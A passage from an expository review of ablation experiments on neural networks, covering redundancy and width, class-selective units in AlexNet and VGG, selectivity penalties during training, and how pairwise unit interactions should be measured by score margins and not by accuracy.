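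Casper and colleagues repeated the test with weights drawn from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, and the results were very similar. This suggests that the variance is the cause, but the experiments do not show how a larger variance leads to repetition. The opposite held in fully connected networks with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data with 10,000 inputs, where the smallest starting weights produced the most repetition. With very large starting weights, those networks developed neither kind of surplus as they grew.

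Larger image networks also changed in different ways as width increased. ResNet-18 on ImageNet gained both removable and repeated units, while Inception-v3 gained removable units and lost repeated ones. ResNet-56 networks that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels gained repeated units but hardly any removable ones, so a network can have many correlated units without having learned a general rule.

Sathish and Sheet (2019), in *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*, made a smaller comparison with LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for handwritten digits. They swapped one first-layer feature map between images, so that the next layer received a realistic map from the wrong image. This hurt LeNet-5 much more than a version with ten times as many parameters in each layer. More of the larger network's filters also responded alike. The result agrees with the other work on width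 but probably exaggerates the difference, because one map is a sixth of LeNet-5's first layer and would be a much smaller share of a wider one.

### Spreading one computation over more units

Networks compared across widths and starting weights may also have learned different ways of solving the task. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the method the same and varied how many units carried it out. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the same kind of addition task as Salah and Yevick, but with remainders after division by 31 instead of 53. Networks that master this task represent the numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles. Using a series of checks, the researchers found this method in all the networks they compared.

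They measured how widely the first hidden layer spread the computation by its effective number of units,

N<sub>eff</sub> = (Σa<sub>j</sub>)² / Σa<sub>j</sub>²,

where a<sub>j</sub> is the overall size of the weights leading out of unit j. If 100 units have equal outgoing weights and the others have none, the formula gives 100. With a standard training method, the layer had about 154 effective units, and about 84 of its 256 units were nearly unused.

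The researchers traced this to a competition between gradients and weight decay during training. At each step, the gradient changes a unit's weights to reduce the error, while weight decay pulls them toward zero. Units with weak gradients can't offset the decay, so their weights shrink. When the researchers rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every unit, the effective number rose to about 254. Adjusting each unit's weight decay instead had practically the same effect. Adjusting both together preserved the original balance between them and left the computation concentrated.

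The researchers then removed units from the first hidden layer of both kinds of network without retraining. The areas in the table cover removals of up to 80% of the layer, and an area of 1 would mean perfect accuracy throughout.

| Test | Concentrated network | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation, area under the curve | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights first, area under the curve | 0.332 | 0.581 |
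| Most damaging unit first, units removed before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first, share removed with accuracy still at least 90% | 62% | 20% |

The distributed network was more robust to all three kinds of damage in the first three rows, even though it started with slightly lower accuracy (97.6% against 99.8%). The difference was smallest under random ablation, where the distributed network's area was about 14% larger. Under targeted ablation, it lasted more than two and a half times as long. An experimenter who used only random ablation would have seriously underestimated how much the networks differed.

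The last row reverses the order. The concentrated network could lose 62% of its units, as long as they were the right ones, compared with 20% for the distributed network. But it also depended entirely on a smaller group of units. A large surplus therefore does not protect a network against the loss of a critical subset, and in these networks the surplus and the critical subset had the same cause.

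Another control makes it more likely that the spread of computation itself produced the tolerance. Sager and colleagues left the gradients unchanged and forced the outgoing weights to be nearly equal. These networks had the same area under the random curve as those with equalised gradients, 0.777, and needed almost the same number of targeted removals. Batch normalisation also spread the computation in these networks and made them more tolerant, which might help explain its effect on the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues.

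Outgoing weights overstated how even the distribution was. The intervention raised the effective share of the layer from 60% to 99% when the formula used outgoing weights, but from 42% to 80% when it used how much removing each unit changed the correct answer's score. It made no difference in a small fully connected network for MNIST, where standard training already spread the weights almost evenly.

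When the networks went on to learn subtraction, the concentrated ones needed an average of 640 passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 1,540 for the distributed ones. In separate runs, permanently removing the nearly unused units before this training increased the concentrated networks' time from 652 passes to 1,204. Much of their advantage evidently came from having those units available for the new task.

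### Sparse networks and convolutional counterparts

In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) tested the robustness of networks with very few connections. Each network had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, with only 1% of the possible connections into those layers, followed by a fully connected output layer. After every pass through the training data, the procedure deleted some of the weakest connections and added the same number of new ones. One version placed the new connections at random, and another placed them where a connection was most likely according to a prediction rule.

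After training, the researchers removed connections in three orders, using four sets of small images of digits, letters or clothing. Removing the largest weights first made accuracy drop almost vertically, reaching its minimum after only a few percent of the connections were gone. The paper gives 1 to 5% in one place and 3 to 10% in another. Random removal reduced accuracy gradually, to its minimum at around 80%. Removing the smallest weights first sometimes reduced accuracy only a little, even with 80% of the connections gone.

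The contrast between random and targeted damage therefore does not depend on a large surplus of connections. Part of the tolerance for losing small weights comes from the training procedure, since the newest connections start near zero and have had little time to grow. The method of placing connections mattered less than the order of removal. Random placement gave more tolerance to losing the smallest weights on all four datasets, while the prediction rule gave slightly more tolerance to random removal on three. These tests removed individual weights, so they do not show how many whole units the networks could lose.

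Neither 2026 study used a standard convolutional network, but there is some evidence that the competition with weight decay also occurs in such networks. Sager and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2019 study of convolutional networks by Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, in which a similar combination of optimiser and weight penalty drove whole filters to zero. This supports the explanation of how units become idle, but does not test whether equalising the gradients would make a convolutional network harder to damage.

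Doimo and colleagues provide the closest direct comparison, because they tracked redundancy while training a convolutional network. Their Wide-ResNet-28 reached zero error on the CIFAR-10 training images after about 160 passes, but random groups of units from its last layer took about 20 more passes to do the same. The extra training thus made the last layer more redundant even though it no longer improved the network's training accuracy. When the researchers stopped training too early or trained without weight decay, random groups did not become interchangeable, however wide the layer was.

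Weight decay thus appears to have opposite effects in the two studies. It left units idle in the addition networks but was necessary for redundancy in the convolutional ones. The findings may be compatible, because Sager and colleagues measured how evenly the outgoing weights were distributed, while Doimo and colleagues measured whether random groups of units could replace the whole layer. A layer could have many idle units and still store its information several times over in the active ones. Measuring both properties in the same convolutional network would show whether this happens.

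## One AlexNet unit removed, with a small average loss and a large loss on some classes

Most ablation experiments report only accuracy averaged over all classes. A unit that helps with only two or three classes hardly affects that average, however much those classes depend on it. In 2018, two groups removed single units from trained networks and came to opposite conclusions about units that respond mainly to one class.

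### Selective units and average performance

Besides measuring random-ablation curves, Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit favoured one class over the others. Their class selectivity index is

selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>),

where μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average output for its favourite class and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average output for all the other classes. For a filter, they first averaged the feature map over all positions in the image. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. If a unit's average output is 3 for trucks and 1 for everything else, its selectivity is 2/4, or 0.5.

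They then ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. Test loss measures error, taking into account the probability the network assigned to the right answer. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to its importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

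Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. Early layers had less selective units, and ablation there did more damage, so pooling the layers can by itself produce a negative correlation. The results were similar when the researchers replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also counts partial information about many classes.

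Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network's performance. They also warned that explaining a network by studying its most selective units, a common approach at the time, could be misleading. But they tested only selectivity for classes and left open whether the result would hold for units that detect features, such as wheels or beds.

The distinction matters more when there are many classes. Suppose a unit responds equally to five classes and not to the others. With ten classes its selectivity is 0.38, but with 365 it is 0.98, because the other four classes barely raise the average over the remaining 364. A bed detector in a network that recognises hundreds of kinds of scene would therefore count as highly class-selective, even though it responds to several of them.

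### What happened when AlexNet lost a bed detector

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, responded with similar experiments on AlexNet and ResNet-18. They trained the networks on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs in 365 scene classes. They removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then measured accuracy on images not used in training.

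Unit 115 in the fifth convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

Each class has the same number of test images, so the overall loss is the average of the 365 class losses. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms contribute

(23 + 15) / 365 = 0.10 points

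to this average, or about half of the overall drop of 0.2. With the 200 images per class that the paper gives, the network lost about 146 correct answers out of 73,000 images. About 46 of these were youth hostels and 30 were bedrooms.

In a network with 365 classes, a single class has little effect on average accuracy. Even if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, the average would drop by only 0.27 points. In a ten-class network, such as one trained on CIFAR-10, a 23-point loss on one class would lower the average by 2.3 points, which an experimenter would be much more likely to notice.

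Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed detector. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet AlexNet, removing a unit that responds to signs on a white background lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. In the three layers the researchers plotted for the Places AlexNet, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. But for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A few classes improved slightly after each removal, which further reduced the average loss.

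The largest of 365 losses will be large partly by chance. Suppose that removing a unit changed the network's answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on ten random images out of 200 in each class. Average accuracy would not change, but the worst-hit of the 365 classes would typically lose about 5 points. Losses of 15, 23 and 50 points are far too large to come from chance alone, which also could not explain why the worst-hit classes match what the unit detects.

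As a control, Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer's outputs at random, so that each new direction was a mixture of all the units, then deleted one direction and rotated the outputs back. This removes as many dimensions as deleting a unit does, but the largest losses on individual classes were smaller. The damage therefore depends on which direction is deleted, and individual units carry more class-specific information than random mixtures do.

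### Groups of units that one class depends on

The network can still use other detectors for a class after losing one, so Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of removing several. For each class, they removed units from the fifth layer one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. On average, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

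For some classes, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Ten units are about 4% of the 256 in the layer, so they form a critical subset for such a class, even though performance on other classes may hardly depend on them. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for choosing the units. If the researchers chose them on the same images they used to measure the damage, chance would somewhat inflate the measured losses.

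Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on training images and measuring the loss of accuracy on held-out ones. They removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512, of a VGG-16 network again trained on the 365 Places classes. They measured how well the network could tell one class from all the others, using balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

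| Units removed | Ski resort against all other classes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the ski-resort score to 64.0%. This balanced score averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects, so it makes the losses look smaller than they are. If the network rejects nearly all the other scenes, it recognises about 63% of ski resorts at a score of 81.4% and about 7% at a score of 53.5%.

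The pattern held for all 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced the average score to 53.0%, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered the average score by only 3.6 points.

The 20-unit groups for different classes must overlap, because 365 separate groups would need 7,300 units and the layer has 512. Removing the ski-resort units must also have reduced accuracy on other scenes, because overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, more than twice what the complete loss of one class could cause. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest visual meaning, such as snow or trees, tended to be important to many classes.

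Random ablation would usually miss these units, because a random group of 20 from this layer contains on average less than one of the 20 that matter most for ski resorts.

Some classes are more fragile than others, though, so a large loss on one class doesn't prove that the removed units were specialised. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network on ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters. When they removed half of the first layer's 64 filters at random, one class lost 30.9 points and another lost only 0.4. Classes that were harder for the intact network seemed to lose more, but with only ten classes the correlation (0.6) could be due to chance.

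The best safeguard is to compare the effects of removing the chosen units and removing random units on the same class, as Zhou and colleagues did. A fragile class would have lost accuracy whichever units were removed.

### Two different averages

The two 2018 papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Morcos and colleagues measured how much removing a unit reduces overall accuracy, while Zhou and colleagues also measured the loss for the class most affected. These two measures can rank the same units in opposite orders.

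In a hypothetical network with 365 classes and two units, removing the first unit lowers accuracy on one class by 23 points and leaves the others unchanged, so average accuracy falls by 0.06 points. Removing the second lowers accuracy on every class by 0.5 points, so the average also falls by 0.5. The second unit is therefore about eight times as important when measured by average loss, but the first is 46 times as important when measured by the loss on the worst-hit class.

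Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit from an AlexNet tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as in the earlier experiments. But in the same network, removing more selective units also tended to cause the largest losses on a single class. The total size of a unit's weights was a useful predictor of both the overall loss and the largest single-class loss.

A unit's selectivity also helped to predict which class its removal would harm most. The researchers trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets and tested it on units from two others. Given only a unit's selectivity for each class, the classifier identified the most-harmed class 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among the 365 classes. It was still wrong most of the time, so the class a unit is most selective for is not a reliable guide to which class will be harmed most.

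*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) suggests that the effect of removing selective units is easier to predict when they are removed as a group. Silencing the units that responded more to faces than to other images tended to hurt recognition more for categories that activated those units more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in performance. Silencing the face units in the first five layers also greatly weakened the sixth layer's response to faces. Face units in later layers thus seem to depend on those in earlier layers, which would be hard to detect by removing one unit at a time.

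The measurements in both 2018 papers are valid, but the claim that selective units are unimportant is too broad. It holds for average performance in the networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a network will still recognise bedrooms after a unit is removed.

How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with batch normalisation, removing single units caused smaller class losses across the convolutional layers, and overall accuracy was similar. Adding 50% dropout to the fifth layer greatly reduced the class losses from removing any of that layer's units. However, overall accuracy was 2% lower, and class losses grew in the fourth layer, which had no dropout, so the dependence on single units had partly moved there.

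### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so even measuring the damage from every ablation could not show whether a network needs selective units to do its task well. A network trained differently might recognise bedrooms without a bed detector.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by controlling selectivity during training. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

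classification loss − α × mean selectivity,

where the mean is taken over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. At α = 0, training proceeds as usual. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting and left the output layer out of the calculation, since its units have to be class-selective.

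The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. The third column shows how much more strongly a unit with that row's mean selectivity responds to its most activating class than to the others.

| α | Mean selectivity | Response to favourite class, relative to the others | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.1 times | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.60% |
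| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times | about the same as at α = 0 |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by 2 points, and the network could lose about two thirds of its selectivity before it did worse than an ordinary one. Reducing mean selectivity below about 0.10 was increasingly harmful.

Lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy in other networks, but it did little harm. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reducing mean selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. In a version of VGG-16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a point and a tenfold reduction lowered it by about 1 point.

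Rewarding selectivity was much more damaging. Even the smallest reward tested significantly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet-20, the reward also left many units permanently silent, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. The researchers therefore switched to a variant of ReLU that keeps units from going silent. Every unit became active again, but accuracy barely recovered.

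A network could in principle keep a class-selective signal despite the penalty by spreading it over several units. Each unit would then look unselective, but a weighted sum of them would still respond to one class. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations of units and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the upper limit on selectivity was almost the same at every setting. There, the penalty may have spread class information across units more than it removed it.

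This is strong evidence that networks can classify images well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. It does not show that an ordinary network would still work well after losing the selective units it already has, because these networks could develop another solution during training. The main results are also averages over all classes, and an average gain of 2 points across 200 classes could include large losses on a few.

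### Selective units early in training

It is puzzling that networks learn selectivity if they can manage with so little of it. To find out why they do, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured the selectivity of units in ResNet-50 networks after each of 90 training passes over ImageNet.

Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass in all four of the network's main blocks of layers. It fell quickly over the next few passes in the first three blocks, though not to zero, but stayed high to the end in the last block.

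The researchers also removed units at different points in training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the early and middle blocks, removing selective units did more damage in the first few training passes than later, especially in the first and third blocks. Random removal in these blocks was about equally harmful throughout training, and always more harmful than removing the most selective units. In the last block, removing the most selective units did more harm than random removal throughout training.

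That reversal differs from the 2018 result, in which selectivity in the later layers was unrelated to importance, possibly because Morcos and colleagues removed selective units one at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues removed increasing numbers of them together. Redundancy among units that favour the same class could hide the damage from single removals.

To test whether the early rise in selectivity is useful, the researchers applied the penalty of Leavitt and Morcos to the first three blocks, with α = −20. Applying it from the start of training clearly lowered final accuracy on both training and validation images, but networks penalized only after the first pass through the training data did about as well as ordinary ones. With a mild penalty of α = −1, the starting time made little difference.

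| Penalty with α = −20 | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Clearly lower |
| From the first to fifth pass onward | Little or none |
| From the start, then switched off after a few passes | Slow recovery, over more than 20 passes |

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network early in training behaves almost like a linear function, so its later layers can pass on crude class signals from the early ones. Consistent with this, the outputs of early and late layers were much more similar during the first few passes through the training data than afterwards. If so, many of the selective units in the early layers of a trained network are left over from a shortcut it no longer uses, which would help explain why removing them does so little harm.

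The timing result is convincing, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers cite other work in which disturbances early in training, such as wrong labels, did permanent harm. A strong penalty could do the same, whatever property it acts on. Rewarding selectivity in the first few passes did not help, so the evidence suggests that networks need some early selectivity, but not that more would be better.

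### Class-level damage and shared neurons in newer networks

Studies from 2026 have found that removing neurons also harms particular classes in other kinds of network. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* identified 26 neurons in a general-purpose audio model that responded to both classical music and jazz. Ablating them affected recognition of those two genres more than ablating random neurons did, while recognition of country and pop improved. Ablating 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech also affected those two classes more than random ablation did, but recognition of other emotions changed only slightly.

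*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) also supports the view that a unit's response is an imperfect guide to its effect. It compared choosing which hidden units to ablate in a vision transformer by their activity with choosing them by their contribution to the output. Choosing by contribution was better at damaging a target class. In the deeper half of the network, ablations based on activity hurt other classes more than the target.

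Neither study shows whether selective units can matter to a network's average performance. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that they can, although they selected neurons by a different property. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which respond in much the same way as a neuron in another, independently trained model. Two neurons counted as a match only if each was the other's closest counterpart, measured by the correlation between their activity on the same inputs.

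They compared Pythia-160M, a small language model, with GPT-2 and found 2,672 shared neurons, or 7% of the 36,864 neurons of that type in Pythia-160M. They set these neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For comparison, they removed the same number of unshared neurons from each layer, with five random draws. Removing the shared neurons worsened the model's predictions sharply, and by more than their number would suggest.

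The shared neurons were selected only by similarity to another model, without any information about damage, yet they turned out to be critical. The layer-matched controls rule out the possibility that they were simply in more sensitive layers.

In separate measurements on language and vision models, Dravid and colleagues found that shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest stay unselective or become less selective. Their selectivity measures differ from the class index because language models have no fixed set of image classes. When the total number of neurons doubles, the number of shared neurons rises by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.6, so they make up a smaller fraction of larger networks.

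The ablation result does not overturn the 2018 correlations, because it comes from one small language model and the researchers removed thousands of neurons at once instead of one at a time. They also matched the control groups by layer but not by activity. If the shared neurons are usually more active, part of the damage may come from the sudden change in signal level, as in Hayne and colleagues' experiments.

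## Removing pairs and ranked groups in small networks

The main experiments in this section use fully connected networks, which have no filters or feature maps. Researchers chose them because they are small enough to test every unit and many pairs. A layer of 20 units has 190 pairs, whereas the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 form about 148 million. However, the results may not carry over to convolutional networks.

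### A digit classifier with 30 hidden units

Meyes and colleagues trained a small classifier on MNIST digits as part of a 2019 ablation study that also damaged and retrained VGG-19, a large convolutional network. The classifier had two hidden layers, with 20 and 10 units, and no biases, so setting a unit's incoming weights to zero removed the unit completely. The intact network classified 94.6% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The researchers then removed units from the first layer one at a time.

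| Unit removed | Loss of overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | Over 80 points lost on 1, 4, 7 and 9, about 30 on 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 25.4 points | Accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Losses mainly on 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Losses mostly on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect |

Units 11, 13 and 18 mattered about as little as unit 6, and the incoming weights of all four had hardly changed from their random starting values. These four units were nearly unused, even though the first layer had only 20 units and removing one of the others almost halved the network's accuracy. The researchers trained 20 more networks and found that accuracy again tended to fall more when they removed units whose weights had changed more during training.

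Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of units from this layer. Removing some pairs reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each unit alone. This difference was largest for units 4 and 16. With units 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still recognised when either unit was removed alone.

The researchers interpret this as redundancy, with both units representing a feature that the network needs to recognise a 6.

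### What a pairwise interaction measures

With D for damage, as before, the interaction between units i and j is

I(i, j) = D(i, j) − D(i) − D(j).

As in the earlier two-unit table, this value is positive for duplicates, zero for units with separate functions and negative for jointly needed units. Other arrangements can produce the same signs, so the sign alone is not enough to identify the arrangement.

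Improvements can make the sign confusing. Removing unit 5 of the digit classifier raised accuracy on one class, the digit 5, by 3.14 points, and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45. Removing both raised it by 5.16 points, more than the sum. An improvement is negative damage, so the interaction is

−5.16 + 3.14 + 0.45 = −1.57 points.

Meyes and colleagues describe both this gain and the losses as greater than the sum of their parts, but the gain and the losses have interactions of opposite sign.

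An interaction measured in accuracy is also an average over images. Each image contributes +1 if the network gets it wrong only when both units are missing, and −1 if the network gets it wrong whenever either unit is missing. If each kind makes up 10% of the images and the rest contribute nothing, the measured interaction is zero, even though the units interact on a fifth of the images. Counting the images that the network gets wrong only when both units are removed, as Meyes and colleagues also did, avoids this cancellation.

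A network also cannot lose more than 100 points of accuracy. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy on the digit 4 by more than 80 points. If removing another unit by itself lowered it by 30 points, the two losses would add up to more than 110 points. Removing both units would have to lower accuracy by less than that sum, so their interaction would be negative whatever the two units did.

### Unrelated units that look like duplicates

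Two units can have a positive interaction in accuracy even if they have nothing in common. A correct answer becomes wrong only when the correct class loses its lead in the scores. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points on some image, and two unrelated units each add 2 points to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1 point, so the answer is still correct, but removing both puts the correct class 1 point behind, and the answer is wrong.

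The interaction in accuracy on this image is +1, the same as for perfect duplicates, although neither unit could replace the other. The table compares this case with three others, all starting from a lead of 3.

| Contribution of the two units | Lead without one unit | Lead without both | Interaction in accuracy | Interaction in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, 2 each | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
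| Duplicates, either one supplies 4 | 3 | −1 | +1 | +4 |
| Unrelated, 4 each | −1 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Jointly needed, together supply 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

A researcher can distinguish the first row from the second, and the third from the fourth, by the correct class's lead, or score margin, but not by accuracy. The lead separates these rows because the contributions of unrelated units to it add up. The researcher can therefore use the same ablations to calculate the interaction from the lead instead of from the number of correct answers.

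The results for the digit classifier are counts of correct answers, so they are compatible with either explanation. Unit 12 contributed to most of the digits, and removing it probably reduced the score margin on many of the 6s that the network still got right. Unit 19 mattered mostly for the digit 1 when removed alone, so it is unlikely to be a backup for recognising a 6. Some of the other pairs may well be redundant, but we would need the score margins to know.

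Even a positive interaction in the lead does not prove that two units carry the same content. A unit in the next layer might respond fully to either of two signals, one for a closed loop and one for a horizontal bar. Each signal then backs up the other, although they describe different parts of the image.

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In source redundancy, the inputs already share information. In mechanistic redundancy, the overlap comes only from how the next step combines them. The paper's example is an output that is on only when two independent inputs, each on half the time, are both on. Each input provides 0.311 bits of information about the output. The measure counts all of it as redundant, even though the inputs are independent, because either input being off is enough to show that the output is off.

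Comparing the two units' activity on the same images helps tell these cases apart. If their outputs rise and fall together and the interaction in the lead is positive, they probably carry the same content. If their outputs are unrelated, the redundancy probably comes from the next layer. Similar activity is not enough without the ablation result, as with the two copies whose final weights were 10.5 and −9.5.

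### Score margins in newer networks

Studies from 2026 have measured interactions in scores instead of accuracy, but in transformers. They mostly removed attention heads, which are larger than a single unit and move information between parts of the input.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) examined how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct name's score normally exceeds the other's by 2.57. Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the correct name changed this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads reduced the lead by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. A simple threshold effect cannot explain this excess, because it is measured in the lead itself.

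In the same experiment, removing heads one at a time was a poor way to find backups. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model, a known backup ranked above another head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they instead ranked heads by how much this effect grew once the three main heads were gone, the figure rose to 94%. Removing other groups of three heads with similar overall effects did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on what the missing heads did, not just on how much their removal disrupted the model.

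Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, interpret the sign of an interaction the opposite way. They studied a transformer that recognises the sprays of particles produced by top quarks. They removed each of the 15 possible pairs from a group of six heads and measured the fall in the average score difference between the two possible answers. They interpret a negative interaction as redundancy, reasoning that one head partly compensates when the other is missing.

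Their most strongly interacting pair does not fit that explanation well. Removing one head alone lowered the score difference by 1.49 and removing the other alone lowered it by about 0.75, but removing both lowered it by only 0.73. Once the first head was gone, removing the second therefore restored about half of the loss, whereas removing a backup should increase the loss. The two heads' average outputs pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.92, where 1 means identical directions). The heads may therefore resemble the copies with weights of 10.5 and −9.5, which largely cancel. Removing one of those copies leaves a large unbalanced signal, while removing both takes away only a small net contribution.

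*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the same convention for a model of biological cells. Removing two internal features together had, on average, 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had about 0.59 times the sum. The paper presents this as evidence of growing redundancy. Overlapping effects show that the features influence some of the same things, but not that the model could do without one as long as it kept the other. In the two-unit cases, a combined effect smaller than the sum is the pattern of joint dependence.

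The word "redundancy" in a paper on interactions can therefore refer to an interaction of either sign. The damage from removing each unit alone is a useful check, because removing a unit with a full backup should do almost no damage.

### Ranking units within one layer and across layers

Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical in wider layers, and testing every larger group is even less practical. Scoring each unit once, ranking the units and removing them in order takes less computation. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018, later revised) did this in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, using fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random starts, or 35 for CIFAR-10, and removed units by setting them to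 zero.

For each image, they recorded only whether a unit was on or off, and calculated three scores from this:

- Entropy measures how much the unit varies. It is highest, at 1 bit, when the unit is on for half the images.
- Mutual information measures how much knowing the unit's state helps to predict the class.
- Their selectivity score measures how different the unit's behaviour is for its most distinctive class than for images in general.

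Suppose one unit is on for exactly five of the ten digits, and another is on for exactly one. If the digits are equally common, the first unit has a mutual information of 1 bit and the second has 0.47 bits. Their selectivities are 1 bit and 3.3 bits, respectively. Ranking by mutual information would therefore protect the first unit, and ranking by selectivity would protect the second.

Amjad and colleagues first ranked the units of both hidden layers together. In MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy lowered accuracy by 51.2 percentage points more than removing 101 random units did. Removing the units with the lowest mutual information first also did more harm than random removal. The less informative units therefore seemed to be more important.

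Ranking the first layer's units separately reversed the relation. Removing the 80 units with the least mutual information left accuracy 21.9 points higher than removing 80 random units from that layer, while removing the 80 with the most left it 47.4 points lower than random removal.

Each first-layer unit carries little information about the class, but the second layer depends on those units to build its own features. Second-layer units are individually more informative, though many are dispensable. In networks trained with dropout, most first-layer units had less mutual information with the class than any second-layer unit, so the combined ranking removed almost the entire first layer before it reached the second.

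This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two first-layer units carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits about the class, and removing them lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points, respectively. Two second-layer units carry 0.5 and 0.6 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more informative unit matters more, but across all four units, the two least informative ones matter most.

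Amjad and colleagues argue that the paradox also explains why Morcos and colleagues found a negative correlation between selectivity and importance. It probably explains only part of that correlation, because the later layers of those convolutional networks, taken separately, showed no relation between the two rather than a positive one. Amjad and colleagues also removed units in growing groups instead of one at a time.

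The positive relation within layers has exceptions too. It was weak or inconsistent in networks with sigmoid units, which use a smooth curve instead of ReLU, and in those that combined batch normalisation with dropout. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, the order of removal hardly mattered, apparently because so many units could replace one another. In FashionMNIST networks trained with dropout, with only 20 units per layer, removing the least selective first-layer units did more harm than removing units at random. Amjad and colleagues suggest that such a narrow layer needs its units to serve more than one class.

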